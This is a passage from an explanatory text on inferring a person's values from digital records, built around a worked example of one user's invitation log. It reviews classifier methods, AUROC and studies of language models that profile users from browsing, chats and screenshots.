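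In practice the program finds the weights itself. It converts the unit's score into a probability of accepting, with a score of 0 meaning 50%, and starts with both weights at zero, so every invitation gets 50%. Each record then changes each weight by a small step size times the error times the feature. With a step size of 0.05, Dana's acceptance of (2,5) raises the weight on closeness by 0.05 × 0.5 × 5 = 0.125, because the probability was 0.5 too low. She declined (3,4), so the probability was 0.5 too high, and the same weight falls by 0.1. Over all eight records, the weight on work falls by 0.2 and the weight on closeness rises by 0.15.

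After this one pass, the unit is on the right side of 50% for seven invitations and exactly at 50% for (3,4). It gives the sister a 54% chance of a "yes". If training continues long enough in small steps, the weights settle into the proportions of the rule that subtracts one and a half times the work. That rule leaves the widest gap on the graph between acceptances and refusals. The sister's chance then falls below 50%, so the predicted answer depends on when training stops.

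A single unit can only represent preferences that rise or fall steadily with each feature. Suppose Dana went out with her family and also with strangers who might be useful at work, but avoided everyone in between. No weighted sum of work and closeness could represent that. A network can represent it with a hidden layer, a set of units between the inputs and the output. One hidden unit could activate when closeness is high and another when it is low. If either is active, the output unit could predict that Dana will go out. A hidden layer also lets one feature change the effect of another, as when closeness matters only on busy nights.

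Adding a hidden layer gives the network many more numbers to learn. A single unit for Dana's log has three, two weights and a cut-off. A hidden layer of ten units brings the total to 41, and eight records barely constrain most of them. The network is also harder to check. If the assistant told Dana that she never goes out with more than two hours of work due, she could correct it, but she could do nothing useful with a list of 41 numbers. The language models now used to read people's records are much larger networks of this kind, and most of their weights come from training on other people's text.

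| Classifier | Mistakes on the eight answers | Prediction for the sister |
|---|---|---|
| Tree trained on all eight | 0 | Decline |
| Tree trained without (3,4) | 1 | Accept |
| Nearest neighbour, closeness counted double | 0 | Accept |
| Nearest neighbour, work counted double | 0 | Decline |
| Unit with equal weights | 0 | Accept |
| Unit that counts work 1.5 times | 0 | Decline |

The zeros for nearest neighbours mean little, since each stored record is its own nearest neighbour. The trees and linear units had to find a rule, but a good fit to the log still didn't decide the one case the assistant was asked about. More invitations, particularly from close relatives on busy nights, would help narrow down the rules. Until it has some, the assistant would do better to show Dana the invitation than to answer it for her.

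### Whose idea of similarity

When the log is too short to show which cases are alike, the assistant needs another source for its idea of similarity, and one option is to ask people. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether a program learns human values faster, and does less harm while learning, when it judges similarity as people do. In their motivating example, a household robot steals some candy and its owner penalises it. The owner wants the robot to avoid other kinds of wrongdoing too, without having to try each one first.

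The programs they studied predict the score of a new action from the scores of known actions, with more similar actions counting for more. This is close to the nearest-neighbour method, except that every past case has some influence. Wynn and colleagues work out a simple case in which a program knows the scores *y*₀ and *y*₁ of two actions and has to predict the score of a third. If the new action has the same similarity *c* to both, the two known actions have similarity *d* to each other, and each action has similarity 1 to itself, then the prediction is

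*c* × (*y*₀ + *y*₁) / (1 + *d*).

Suppose the robot has learned that two kinds of theft score −30 each, where 0 is neutral, and that *d* is 0.5. It must now predict the score for refusing to pay a taxi driver. If its owner would put the similarity to theft at 0.6, the right prediction is 0.6 × (−60) / 1.5 = −24. A robot that puts the similarity at 0.2 predicts −8 and may well refuse to pay. The error is proportional to the gap between the owner's similarity estimate and the robot's. In this analysis, misjudging how new actions resemble old ones also appears to do more damage than misjudging how the old ones resemble each other.

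For the experiment with human data, the researchers wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or going to a concert with one's daughter. Two hundred people rated how similar pairs of actions were. Another 200 rated the actions from 0 to 100 on ten qualities, including morality, honesty, loyalty and enjoyability, with 20 people rating each quality. In each of 1,000 rounds, the program chose one of ten actions drawn from a set of 25 and received roughly that action's average human rating as a reward. The researchers counted every choice with a rating below 50 as bad. They then tested the program on the other 25 actions, without letting it learn further.

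The similarity scores came from 20 language models of different kinds and agreed modestly with people's scores, with rank correlations from 0.06 to 0.40. Models that agreed more with people generally performed better, especially on actions that had not appeared during learning. For morality, the correlation between agreement and average reward was 0.36 during learning and 0.63 on the new actions. This correlation could have other causes, such as some models being better at everything, so the researchers also moved each model's similarity scores gradually towards the human ones. Performance improved for every model.

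In a control experiment, a program that used people's own similarity ratings chose about 38 bad actions in 1,000 rounds while learning about morality, compared with 594 for a program that judged similarity by the length of the description. In separate simulations, when the similarity scores were inaccurate enough, the program did worse than a standard method that didn't use similarity.

For four of the ten qualities, however, programs with more human-like similarity scores chose slightly more bad actions while learning. These qualities were morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty. Wynn and colleagues explain that the additional bad actions were mostly rated just under 50, and that the same programs chose far fewer of the actions rated near 0. That would be better for most users, but human-like similarity still reduced serious mistakes more reliably than mistakes in general. The task is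 also easy for language models. When nine of them played the game directly, most averaged less than one immoral choice.

For an assistant that serves one person, the bigger problem is that the ratings were averages over 20 people. The benefit on new actions disappeared for ratings of difficulty, and among the other nine qualities it was weakest for enjoyment. People probably differ more over how difficult or enjoyable an action is than over whether stealing is wrong. The researchers suggest that such differences explain the result for difficulty, and they propose studying similarity judgements that match one individual's. Most people might say that a sister's invitation is more like one from a best friend than like one from a colleague on an equally busy night, and an assistant that adopted this view would predict that Dana accepts. It would be relying on what is normal for other people,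 which may be a sensible starting point but isn't evidence about her.

### From answers to value labels

None of the predictions so far is about a value. Each invitation in Dana's log is labelled "accepted" or "declined", but nothing in the log is labelled "high in benevolence", so no classifier can learn that label from her log alone. Developers need records from many other people who have filled in a values questionnaire. Each of those people becomes one training example, with features that summarise their whole log and a label from their questionnaire. Dana's eight invitations, which were eight examples for the first task, become a single unlabelled example.

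Such a classifier learns which behaviour goes with which answers across a population. It might find that people who turn down family invitations tend to score lower on benevolence. If Dana turns them down because her family quarrels over dinner, the classifier will misjudge her benevolence, and its confidence will rise as she turns down more of them.

To simplify the labels, researchers often split the sample at the median and label the upper half "High" in a value and the lower half "Low". Two people on either side of the median then get opposite labels even if their answers were almost the same. The labels also depend on who else took part, so Dana could be High in achievement in a national sample and Low among her colleagues.

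The usual accuracy measure for these classifiers is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve shows how many of the true Highs a program finds, and how many Lows it mislabels as High, as its cut-off moves from strict to lenient. The area under the curve is the probability that the program gives a higher score to a randomly chosen High than to a randomly chosen Low. Guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%.

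Dana's log can serve as an example, with acceptances in place of Highs. Four acceptances and four refusals make 16 pairs of one accepted and one refused invitation. If the program ranks invitations only by how little work is due, the accepted one ranks higher in 14 pairs and ties in one, which counts as half. The AUROC is 14.5/16, or 91%. Ranking by closeness alone gives 13/16, or 81%.

The AUROC has an advantage over the share of correct answers when one label is rare. In a sample where 92% of people don't smoke, a program that labels everyone a non-smoker is right 92% of the time, but its AUROC is 50%. An AUROC of 60% means that the program ranks six pairs in ten correctly, though people can easily misread it as meaning that six people in ten get the right label.

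### A month of browsing

*Predicting Demographics, Moral Foundations, and Human Values from Digital Behaviours* (Kalimeri, Beiró and colleagues, 2017) is the most thorough early test on ordinary digital behaviour. A marketing company recruited 7,633 Americans whose mix of gender, age, education and income was fairly close to census figures. They filled in questionnaires, including Schwartz's, and shared a month of data, which was desktop web browsing for 5,008 of them and phone browsing and app use for the other 2,625. The researchers left out people who had visited too few websites.

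They arranged the data in a table with a row for each person, a column for each website or app, and the frequency of visits in the cells. They then trained random forests of up to 600 trees to predict each characteristic. To test the forests, they used five-fold cross-validation, dividing the participants into five groups, training on four, testing on the fifth, and repeating until each group had been the test group once. Each forest was therefore tested only on people whose data had not been used to train it.

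The forests predicted values only a little better than chance, with an average AUROC of around 60%:

| Characteristic | Best AUROC from any data source |
|---|---|
| Universalism | 62% |
| Hedonism, tradition | 60% |
| Achievement, conformity | 59% |
| Power, security, stimulation | 58% |
| Self-direction | 57% |
| Benevolence | 56% |
| Gender | 90% |
| Ethnicity | 74% |
| Having children | 72% |
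| Age group | 71% |
| Income, political affiliation | 60% |
| Education | 59% |

These figures are slightly inflated, because each is the best of four results from different data sources. The differences between values are too small to support firm conclusions, since scores often varied by several points from one test group to another. But benevolence, one of the two values that matter most for Dana's decision, had the lowest score, and app use alone predicted it no better than chance (an AUROC of 50%).

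Demographic characteristics were generally easier to predict than values, though income and education were about as hard. Part of the difficulty was that several characteristics had more than two categories. The AUROC for political affiliation was 60% with four options, but 70% when the program only had to tell Democrats from Republicans.

The apps and websites the forests relied on most suggest what they had learned. Using a Bible app counted towards conservation, the group of values made up of security, conformity and tradition. Using Snapchat counted against conservation and towards the opposite group, openness to change. But Snapchat use was also a leading sign that someone was between 18 and 24. The forests may therefore have been inferring that someone was young and predicting the values typical of young people. If so, they would give a cautious and devout 20-year-old the wrong profile.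 Checking how well age and gender alone predict the same values could test this.

Kalimeri and colleagues describe two of Schwartz's value groups the wrong way round. In Schwartz's theory, self-transcendence consists of benevolence and universalism, and self-enhancement consists of power and achievement. The mistake is probably only in the description. In their results, for example, avoiding the eBay app was a sign of self-transcendence and also of both benevolence and universalism, as one would expect if the scores are labelled correctly. Either way, the best AUROC was 59% for both groups.

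The researchers suggest two reasons for the weak results. First, they had only website addresses, so two people who spent the same time on Wikipedia looked identical whatever they read. Second, values may show only on particular occasions, and more clearly in what people write than in which sites they visit. A longer log of the same kind would probably not have helped much, because among the most active desktop users, adding more websites to each person's record made little difference after about 40.

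### Words and likes

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2014) had already tested the idea that values show more clearly in writing. For *Understanding Individuals' Personal Values from Social Media Word Use*, they recruited users of the discussion site Reddit and analysed the writing of 799 who had made at least 100 posts, with an average of more than 20,000 words per person. They used a standard dictionary to sort the words into categories such as family, work, anxiety and swearing, then compared how often each person used each category with that person's answers to a 21-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire.

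Many of the links made sense. People who scored high on conservation swore less and wrote more about family. Those high on self-enhancement wrote more about work, and those high on hedonism wrote more about music and leisure. But each link was weak, with correlations below 0.2, and combining them did not help much. The best classifiers reached AUROCs between 56% and 61%, so 20,000 words of writing predicted values no better than a month of browsing did. For openness to change, one of the two best-predicted groups, the program correctly labelled 59% of the Highs and 57% of the Lows.

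Chen and colleagues also report correlations of 0.35 to 0.41 between predicted and actual scores, which seem better than the classifiers' results but are hard to reconcile with them. If scores roughly follow bell curves, such correlations should go with AUROCs of 66% to 69%, and an AUROC of 60% corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.22. The paper describes cross-validation for the classifiers but not for the correlations, so the correlations may partly reflect how well the model fits people in its training data.

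A score of this kind can still help choose among many people. The researchers give the example of finding volunteers. If a site ranks its users by predicted self-transcendence and invites those at the top, most of the people invited will be above average on that value, and a few wrong invitations do little harm. Dana's assistant serves only her, so accurate predictions about other people can't offset its errors about her values.

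Results for personality are much better. *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) used the Facebook pages that 86,220 volunteers had "liked" to predict their answers to a 100-item personality questionnaire. The predictions correlated with the answers at 0.56, compared with 0.49 for judgements by the volunteers' Facebook friends. By the same conversion, 0.56 is equivalent to an AUROC of about 76%.

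This result is about traits such as how outgoing someone is, though people sometimes cite it as evidence that computers know us better than our friends do. As Kalimeri and colleagues point out, the same project also tried to predict Schwartz's values from likes. The scores were low and were reported only in the supplementary material. Since both predictions used the same kind of data, the low scores are a good reason to think that values are harder to predict than personality. Outgoing people do things that are easy to count, such as calling and meeting others, while someone who cares about fairness may show it in many different ways.

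Random variation in people's questionnaire answers could also lower the scores, because a program cannot predict it. Researchers estimate this variation by checking how well the items for one value agree with each other. In the browsing study, this consistency ranged from 0.60 for tradition to 0.86 for achievement. Even at 0.60, a perfect program could reach a correlation of about 0.77 with the questionnaire, far above 0.22. In the Reddit study, consistency was as low as 0.27 for one of the ten values, which is partly why the study combined them into five broader dimensions.

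A more basic objection is that questionnaires may be the wrong standard. In *Values in Words*, Boyd and colleagues (2015) collected language, questionnaire answers and reports of behaviour from 767 people. They concluded that questionnaires describe people's values inadequately and that what people wrote freely predicted their behaviour better. Youyou and colleagues found that computer judgements of personality predicted some life outcomes better than people's own ratings did. If these findings hold for values inferred from logs, a program that disagrees with Dana's questionnaire is not necessarily wrong. But its developers would need evidence that it is right, for instance that it predicts what she does later more accurately than her questionnaire does.

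Some more recent work avoids questionnaires by labelling the values expressed in text. *Whose Values?* (2025) describes a classifier that other researchers trained on such labels. They applied it to 11.4 million Reddit comments and built value profiles of 19,000 users. Users with less similar profiles tended to disagree with each other more. This suggests that the profiles capture real differences between users, though these could be differences in political allegiance as much as in values. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) applies a similar approach to whole online communities and presents the results only as a complement to surveys.

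*SOLAR* (2025) replaces the trained classifier with the language model GPT-4o, which first lists the values it finds in a comment and then matches them to Schwartz's. This removes the need for thousands of labelled examples. But the label still describes the comment rather than the person who wrote it, and people sometimes write things they don't believe, or defend a value mainly because others in the discussion share it.

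## Language models that read a user's record

A general language model doesn't need the labelled examples that classifiers depend on. It has learned from large amounts of text what people mean by "family" or "ambition", so a developer can give it a log and a definition of each value and ask for ratings. It can also interpret messages. Suppose Dana's log included her texts, and on the night of (3,4) she had written that she couldn't come because she had promised a colleague the figures by nine. A program that counts words would classify this as work. A language model can recognise the promise, which may be better evidence of Dana's reliability than of her ambition. It can also attach the message to its conclusion so that Dana can check the conclusion.

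The same fluency lets a language model make an error that a decision tree can't: besides getting Dana's answer wrong, it can invent a motive for it. From the eight invitations alone, it could write that Dana hides behind her work because company drains her. That story roughly fits the refusals, but hours of work and closeness are no evidence of how company makes her feel. Citations are only a partial safeguard, since a message can be genuine and still have little to do with the claim it is cited for.

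### From screenshots to motives

Zhao and colleagues want personal AI systems to work out why people do things as well as what they do. Their method, behavior latticing, builds up from a person's computer use in layers:

1. A program takes screenshots as the user types and clicks, and a small language model transcribes and summarises them.
2. The summaries supply observations, which are plain statements of fact. One might be that the user asked a chatbot to make a paragraph more theoretical and then rejected the result as pretentious.
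3. A stronger model goes through each day's observations, looking for groups that recur or conflict. For each group it writes an "insight" about the user's motives and lists the observations behind it.
4. The model does the same with the insights from all the days. The final insights come with a note of the contexts they apply to and a trail of evidence back to the first layer.

One observation can support several insights. The paper gives the example of someone who juggles administrative tasks, volunteers for extra duties and has a pile of unfinished urgent work. The first two observations together suggest that she takes on too much, while the first and third suggest that she is putting off the urgent work. Systems that group only recent or similar observations would miss many such links. One participant knew that he checked his Instagram likes, his ranking in coding competitions and his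 peers' salaries, but had never connected the three. The system connected them and inferred that he judges himself by external measures.

The administrative example also shows how much freedom the model has in interpreting behaviour. The same behaviour supports two different motives, and the one the system reports depends on what other information it considers alongside that behaviour.

To test the insights, Zhao and colleagues asked nine people to record at least four days of computer use and then rate statements about themselves. Half were insights. The other half came from General User Models, an earlier system that keeps closer to the facts, with statements such as that a person uses a particular timer website when working. The scale ran from −3 to 3:

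| Rating | Insights | Factual statements |
|---|---|---|
| "Reveals something important about who I am" | 1.17 | −0.37 |
| "Is accurate" | 1.30 | 1.72 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the insights were deeper but no less accurate, because the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08). That conclusion seems too strong, since the insights did score lower, as one would expect of statements that go beyond the facts, and 174 ratings from nine people are too few to rule out a real loss of accuracy.

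Some of the mistakes came from the short record. One participant said that several insights described her only as she was that week, because the system had observed her during spring break. Others came from the model's own judgement of what is good for people. It found that a researcher's evenings of cooking with friends took time from his research, and treated this as a problem. He agreed that they took time from his research, but not that this was a problem. An assistant that read Dana's log the same way might treat her sister as a distraction.

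A second study tested whether the insights were useful. Twelve other people recorded their screens, and an agent called Dawn used the two most relevant insights to propose ways to help with each of their current tasks. A comparison agent had only facts about the task. For one user's report on social media, the comparison agent offered to draft an outline. Dawn had inferred that she switched between websites when she felt unsure of her work, so it offered to divide the report into small tasks with planned breaks.

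Participants rated 140 proposals for help on a scale from 1 to 7. Dawn's proposals averaged 4.60 for meeting participants' underlying needs, compared with 3.84 for the comparison agent's, and both averaged 4.87 for immediate usefulness. When the agents carried out a sample of the proposals, they completed 72% of them, and participants rated the quality slightly below the middle of the scale. It would take a longer study to find out whether the help let anyone finish a report sooner or learn more by writing it.

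### Recalling facts and predicting decisions

A memory system could retrieve all eight of Dana's answers and still be unable to work out what to tell her sister. Companies that sell memory for AI systems compete on how reliably their products find what a user said. *Beyond Recall* (Gulaya, 2026) instead proposes testing "representational accuracy", or how well a system captures the way a particular person gets from facts to judgements. Even choosing which facts matter takes some interpretation. When Gulaya gave several memory systems the same facts and asked each for the ten most relevant to a question, any two lists overlapped by about 8% on average.

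Gulaya's alternative is the Behavioral Specification, a document of about 5,000 words on how one person reasons. A program called Base Layer produces it in five steps:

1. It imports the person's writing and removes duplicates.
2. A language model extracts short statements built on 46 fixed phrases, such as "avoids", "fears" and "refuses to". The fixed list steers it away from biography and towards behaviour.
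3. The program indexes the source passages, so that a reader can trace a claim back to the text.
4. A second model turns the statements into three parts. "Anchors" are the person's basic principles, "core" is an essay on their values and beliefs, and "predictions" cover what they tend to do in particular situations.
5. A third model writes a summary that ties the parts together.

The predictions include warnings about when they don't apply. The prediction for Saint Augustine is that, when asked about one of his own past failures, he will go over it in detail before drawing any lesson. The warning is that he does not do this with other people's failures.

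Gulaya tested the method on the autobiographies of 14 historical figures. One half of each book supplied the Specification. The other half supplied 39 questions about what the person did or would expect, with the book's own text as the answer. Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small language model, answered the questions with different kinds of help, and five language models scored its answers from 1 to 5. For the nine people the model knew least about beforehand, the average gains over no help at all were:

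| Help given to the model | Gain |
|---|---|
| Specification alone | 0.68 |
| All extracted facts and the Specification | 0.89 |
| The first half of the book, unprocessed | 0.91 |

The Specification therefore achieved three quarters of the raw text's gain at about a twenty-fifth of the length. That much compression is useful when a record is too long or too expensive to reread for every question. However, the unprocessed half-book did at least as well as anything else in the table, so the result doesn't show that an interpretation is better than the record itself.

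An explicit interpretation clearly helped on some questions. The conquistador Bernal Díaz describes Hernán Cortés being offered an arm to lean on as he climbed a temple's 114 steps. Given all the extracted facts, the model predicted that Cortés would accept. With the Specification added, it predicted that he would refuse because he led by sharing the physical work, and in the book he does refuse. The Specification sometimes made answers worse on questions that only required finding a fact.

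The scoring scale makes the overall gain look larger than it is. A score of 1 means the model refused to answer or missed the point, and 2 means it made a wrong prediction. Adding the facts and the Specification raised 55% of answers by at least one level, but well over half of these only went from 1 to 2. Hedging fell from 41% of answers to 0.4%. Gulaya counts this as a success, and for some purposes it is. But if Dana's assistant can't tell whether she would accept, it should say so, and this scale would give it a higher score for a wrong guess.

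Gulaya also gave the model Specifications of the wrong people. Compared with no help, deliberately mismatched Specifications lowered scores by 0.25, another subject's Specification chosen at random raised them by 0.15, and the right one raised them by 0.35. So the content matters, but a fair part of the benefit seems to come from descriptions that would suit many people.

An autobiography is also a much richer source than a log, because its author explains his choices and reports what he believed when he made them. In Dana's case, P4, the premise that a system can work out values from described actions, has to hold without that information.

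### A month of chat against a questionnaire

The study by Yun and colleagues comes closer to an ordinary user's record. Twenty people, all in their twenties, chatted with Day, a chatbot running on Claude Sonnet 4. Its instructions, which didn't mention values, were to behave like a curious friend. On average, participants sent 159 messages over 24 days, about food, games, boyfriends and doctoral applications. A language model then read each person's chats and filled in the 57-item values questionnaire on their behalf, giving a reason for every answer. Participants also filled it in themselves.

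The model's ratings matched theirs exactly 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time. The second figure sounds better than it is. Two people who picked numbers from 1 to 6 at random would land within a point of each other 44% of the time, and real answers cluster more than random ones do. A fairer measure is weighted kappa, which is 0 when two sets of ratings agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. It penalises large misses more than small ones. Results for some of the 19 values were:

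| Value | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Humility | 59% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 79% | 0.41 |
| Benevolence (caring for people close to one) | 76% | 0.33 |
| Tradition | 54% | 0.15 |
| Face (protecting one's public image) | 51% | 0.07 |
| Self-direction (thinking for oneself) | 75% | 0.01 |

The last row shows why the choice of measure matters. The model's scores for independent thinking were within a point of participants' own three times in four, but it was essentially unable to tell who valued it more. Almost everyone in the group probably rated it highly, so a high guess was nearly right for anyone. Across all the values, the model's scores correlated with participants' own at about 0.58. Some of that correlation may also reflect priorities that most people share, and a comparison with the average profile would show how much.

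The model tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition. Yun and colleagues suspect that this bias comes from the text language models are trained on. The chats may be another cause, because only 6% of the topics the system extracted from them concerned culture, and a person can be devout without mentioning it to a chatbot.

The model often assumed that people didn't care about things they hadn't mentioned. It gave one man 2 out of 6 for caring about his country's stability because he never thought about it, according to the model, but he had given himself 5. It gave another man 2 for caring about nature, though he had given himself 6. The model also read too much into small remarks. It cited one participant's cheap but good kebab lunch as evidence that he didn't want to be wealthy. A woman who had joked about being embarrassed to exist received 6 for wanting never to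 be shamed, with a stated confidence of 95%. She had given herself 3 and explained that she doesn't really care what other people think of her.

The model sometimes found evidence that word counts would miss. One man had never discussed national security as such, but the model inferred a moderate concern for national stability from his strategy games, his reading about AI risk and his plans for law school. It gave him a 5, which matched his own answer.

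Participants then saw two charts of their values, one from their own questionnaire and one from the model, without knowing which was which. Fifteen of the 20 thought the questionnaire's chart described them better, and five chose the model's. Some of the five had good reasons: one realised that she had misread some of the questions, and another said that she always picks the middle of a scale. By the end, 13 of the 20 agreed that AI can understand human values, but only seven thought that it can have them.

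### What agreement with a portrait proves

In 1948 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test. A week later he gave each of them what was supposedly a sketch of their own character, but every student got the same text, which he had assembled largely from an astrology book. It said, among other things, that they wanted other people to like them and had abilities they weren't using. On average, the students rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5. People readily accept a description that is vague, flattering or true of nearly everyone, especially if they believe it was written about them.

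The 13 people who ended up convinced and the high ratings for depth are therefore weak evidence that the model was right about the participants. One insight that Zhao and colleagues report as accurate is that a participant pursues several commitments without a clear focus, which would be true of many students. Flattery can't explain the ratings, because many of the insights were about procrastination or envy. But a participant who said that a therapist would have needed several meetings to reach the same conclusion was describing how the insight felt, and Forer's students might have been just as impressed.

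Yun and colleagues' study contains a useful check on this tendency. Participants wrote questions that they would ask a potential friend, and four AI personas answered on their behalf. Without knowing which was which, participants rated how much each answer was like them, from 1 to 6:

| What the persona used | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The person's chats | 4.83 |
| The person's questionnaire scores | 4.62 |
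| Randomly chosen values | 3.70 |
| The opposite of the person's values | 2.27 |

A persona with random values still scored 3.70, and some participants said they had given it middling marks because it was nice or general. Only the further 1.1 points are evidence that the model learned something from the chats, and not all of that difference concerns values, because participants were also judging whether the answer sounded like them. The opposite persona is a less informative comparison, because someone can reject the reverse of their values without being able to pick out their own description from those of ten similar people.

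Agreement is even weaker evidence once the person has read the model's reasons. The researcher with the cooking habit briefly wondered whether his life was in disarray. The man with the low score for national stability began to side with the model against his own answer when he read its explanation that he never thinks about the subject. He may have learned something about himself, or he may have given in to a fluent argument based only on the topic not coming up.

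Disagreement isn't conclusive either. One woman rated her concern for nature at 5, and the model gave her 2. She still said she cared, but admitted she was doing little about it. Her questionnaire answer seems to reflect what she endorses, and the model's score seems to reflect what she does.

A person's agreement with the portrait is most informative when they could easily have disagreed. The portrait should contain claims that would be false of many other people, and the person should commit to an answer before seeing it. Dana's agreement that she values both family and work would prove almost nothing. It would be better to have her write down which of two named friends she would cancel on during a busy week, and then check whether the assistant picks the same one.

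### Different values in different relationships

Koo and colleagues used a test of this kind for Value Faces, their system that reads a person's chat histories. It produces a separate profile of the person for each relationship, instead of a single profile.

The system splits each history into conversations wherever two hours pass without a message. A language model rates how strongly the user shows each of Schwartz's ten values in each conversation, from 1 (the opposite of the value) to 5. It can also answer "no data". In early trials without that option, the model gave low ratings to values that hadn't come up, the same error that affected Yun and colleagues' participants.

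The model also gives two scores from 0 to 100, one for how much the conversation reveals about values in general and one for how clearly it shows each value. The weight of a rating in the final profile is

(0.2 + 0.8 × insight / 100) × confidence / 100.

Suppose Dana has two conversations with her sister. In the first, Dana talks her sister through a bad week at work, and the model rates Dana's benevolence at 5, with an insight score of 90 and a confidence of 80. In the second, they settle who will bring dessert, and the model rates her benevolence at 3, with an insight score of 10 and a confidence of 30. The weights are 0.736 and 0.084, so her benevolence towards her sister comes to about 4.8, compared with a plain average of 4. This weighting is sensible as long as the model's confidence is reliable, but its 95% confidence about the woman who joked about embarrassment is a reason to doubt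 that.

Koo and colleagues tested whether the profiles differ by building them from 70% of each person's conversations and using them to match the remaining conversations to the right relationship. The system matched 36.8% correctly, compared with 23.0% for guessing. The difference is real, since 16 of the 18 participants scored above their own chance level, but a single conversation evidently reveals little. Some of the difference may also come from subject matter. People talk to an adviser about deadlines and to friends about weekends, so a model may detect more achievement in conversations with the adviser even if the person doesn't value achievement more in that relationship.

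Before they saw their profiles, participants answered questions such as whether they showed more achievement towards one person than towards another. Leaving out neutral answers, they agreed with the system about the direction 71.2% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. The system's output couldn't have swayed them because they hadn't seen it yet, and a vague portrait wouldn't have helped because each question had two opposite answers. However, the system chose up to ten questions for each person from the differences it found largest, so its accuracy on smaller differences would probably be lower.

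In a third check, ratings of neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle tended to rise together, with an average correlation of 0.26, while those of opposite values correlated at −0.17, as the theory predicts. This result is less persuasive because the instructions told the model to act as a specialist in Schwartz's theory, so some of the pattern may come from the model's knowledge of the theory.

An assistant that uses a separate profile for each relationship avoids a misleading average. If Dana defers to her mother and argues with her manager, a single profile would describe her as moderately independent, which doesn't match how she behaves with either of them. One participant had a low self-direction score in a particular friendship, which he took to mean that he plays a supportive role there. An assistant drafting his messages to that friend should probably keep him in that role. Advising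 someone on whether to change careers is harder, because the decision isn't tied to a single relationship, and Koo and colleagues deliberately don't treat any profile as more authentic than the others.

### Using a profile to give advice

An assistant that has a user's profile must still decide which parts of it are relevant to a question. Poole and Jahanbakhsh take the profile from a questionnaire, so their study separates this problem from the difficulty of inferring values.

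For each question, a language model marks every value as relevant (1), partly relevant (0.5) or irrelevant (0). The system multiplies these marks by the user's adjusted scores, which are negative for values that matter less to the user than average, and picks the two highest products. Suppose Dana asks whether to move to another city for a better job. Her scores for caring and achievement are the ones worked out earlier, and the others are invented:

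| Value | Dana's score | Relevance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring for people close to her | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Achievement | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Personal security | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Humility | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stimulation | −0.8 | 0.5 | −0.4 |

The assistant is told to align its advice with caring and achievement, which are briefly defined, and to give less weight to stimulation. Humility matters more to Dana than achievement does, but the instruction omits it because it has little to do with the move.

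Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested this on invented dilemmas in which two values conflict. They chose 152 varied profiles from a survey of 959 Americans and had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, write advice for each. Another language model rated how strongly the advice expressed each relevant value. The main measure was the rank correlation between those ratings and the user's profile, which is 1 if the values come in the same order:

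| What the model received | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 0.131 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.133 |
| All 19 values, with priorities | 0.292 |
| The selected values | 0.372 |
| The selected values, plus extra training for each | 0.522 |

Demographic information made almost no difference, which is a good reason not to use it as a stand-in for a person's values. The full profile helped, but the selected values helped more. Zhao and colleagues found a similar problem with Dawn, which gave generic proposals when it received too many insights at once. The extra training in the last row used LoRA, which adds a small set of adjustable weights to a model without changing the original ones. Poole and Jahanbakhsh trained one such set for each value.

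Human readers noticed much less of a change. When 51 people rated how strongly the advice expressed particular values, on a scale from 1 to 6, selecting values raised the average rating for the targeted values from 4.44 to 4.62. The strongest method also lowered ratings of the advice's reasoning. On a scale from 1 to 5, a language model rated the reasoning 3.41, compared with 4.00 for advice with no personalisation. Human ratings fell less, from 4.10 to 3.88.

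The method was also least effective at aligning advice with the values of people who put power, status or achievement first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suggest that this is because language models tend to give caring and cautious answers by default. If so, an assistant's advice would reflect Dana's concern for her sister more readily than another user's wish to get rich, even if the assistant had an accurate profile of each.

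Selecting only two values also makes a mistake in the profile more harmful. Suppose Dana's assistant inferred her values from her chats and overestimated self-direction, as Yun and colleagues' model did, scoring it 1.2 when her true score is 0.2. Self-direction is relevant to moving away for a job, so it would replace achievement in the top two. Dana would get advice about her sister and her independence, but not about whether the job was any good.

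## Choice models: from predicted actions to weights on values

A value profile can list both family and achievement as important to Dana without showing how much work she would put off for an evening with her sister. Choice models estimate such trade-offs by describing each option in terms of a few considerations, then finding which weights on those considerations best explain the person's choices.

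Weights are useful because they may carry over to situations the log doesn't cover. Suppose Dana's assistant learns to draft reports and offers to do one of the three hours of work she has due after her sister's invitation. No past invitation came with such an offer. If Dana declines on busy nights because the work has to get done, the offer should make her more likely to accept the invitation. If busy days leave her too tired to go out, it should make little difference. Both explanations fit a log of refusals on busy nights, so a forecast that is right about ordinary evenings could be wrong about this one.

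Economists often face the same problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reviews their methods alongside those of machine learning. For example, Denmark has taxed new cars heavily for so long that past data are little help in predicting what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues inferred people's preferences about cars under the existing tax and used them to simulate alternatives. In the simulations, a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol left most people better off, raised revenue and cut emissions. Simulations can't confirm their own assumptions, but there is some direct evidence that inferred preferences can predict behaviour under new conditions. Todd and Wolpin fitted a model to the control group of a field experiment, and it accurately predicted how behaviour changed in the treated group.

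Fu and colleagues compared two ways of using demonstrations to train a simulated four-legged "ant" to walk. When they disabled two of its legs, the ant that had learned to imitate the movements failed completely, but an ant trained with a reward function inferred from the demonstrations could develop a new crawling gait.

### The logistic choice rule

The simplest choice model gives the probability that Dana accepts an invitation:

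P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(*u* − *c*)))

Here *u* is the weighted sum of the considerations in favour of going, *c* is the appeal of staying in, and *b* is how consistent her choices are. exp(*x*) means 2.718 raised to the power *x*. When *u* equals *c*, the probability is 50%. Dana chooses at random if *b* is zero. If *b* is very large, she almost always picks the option with the higher score.

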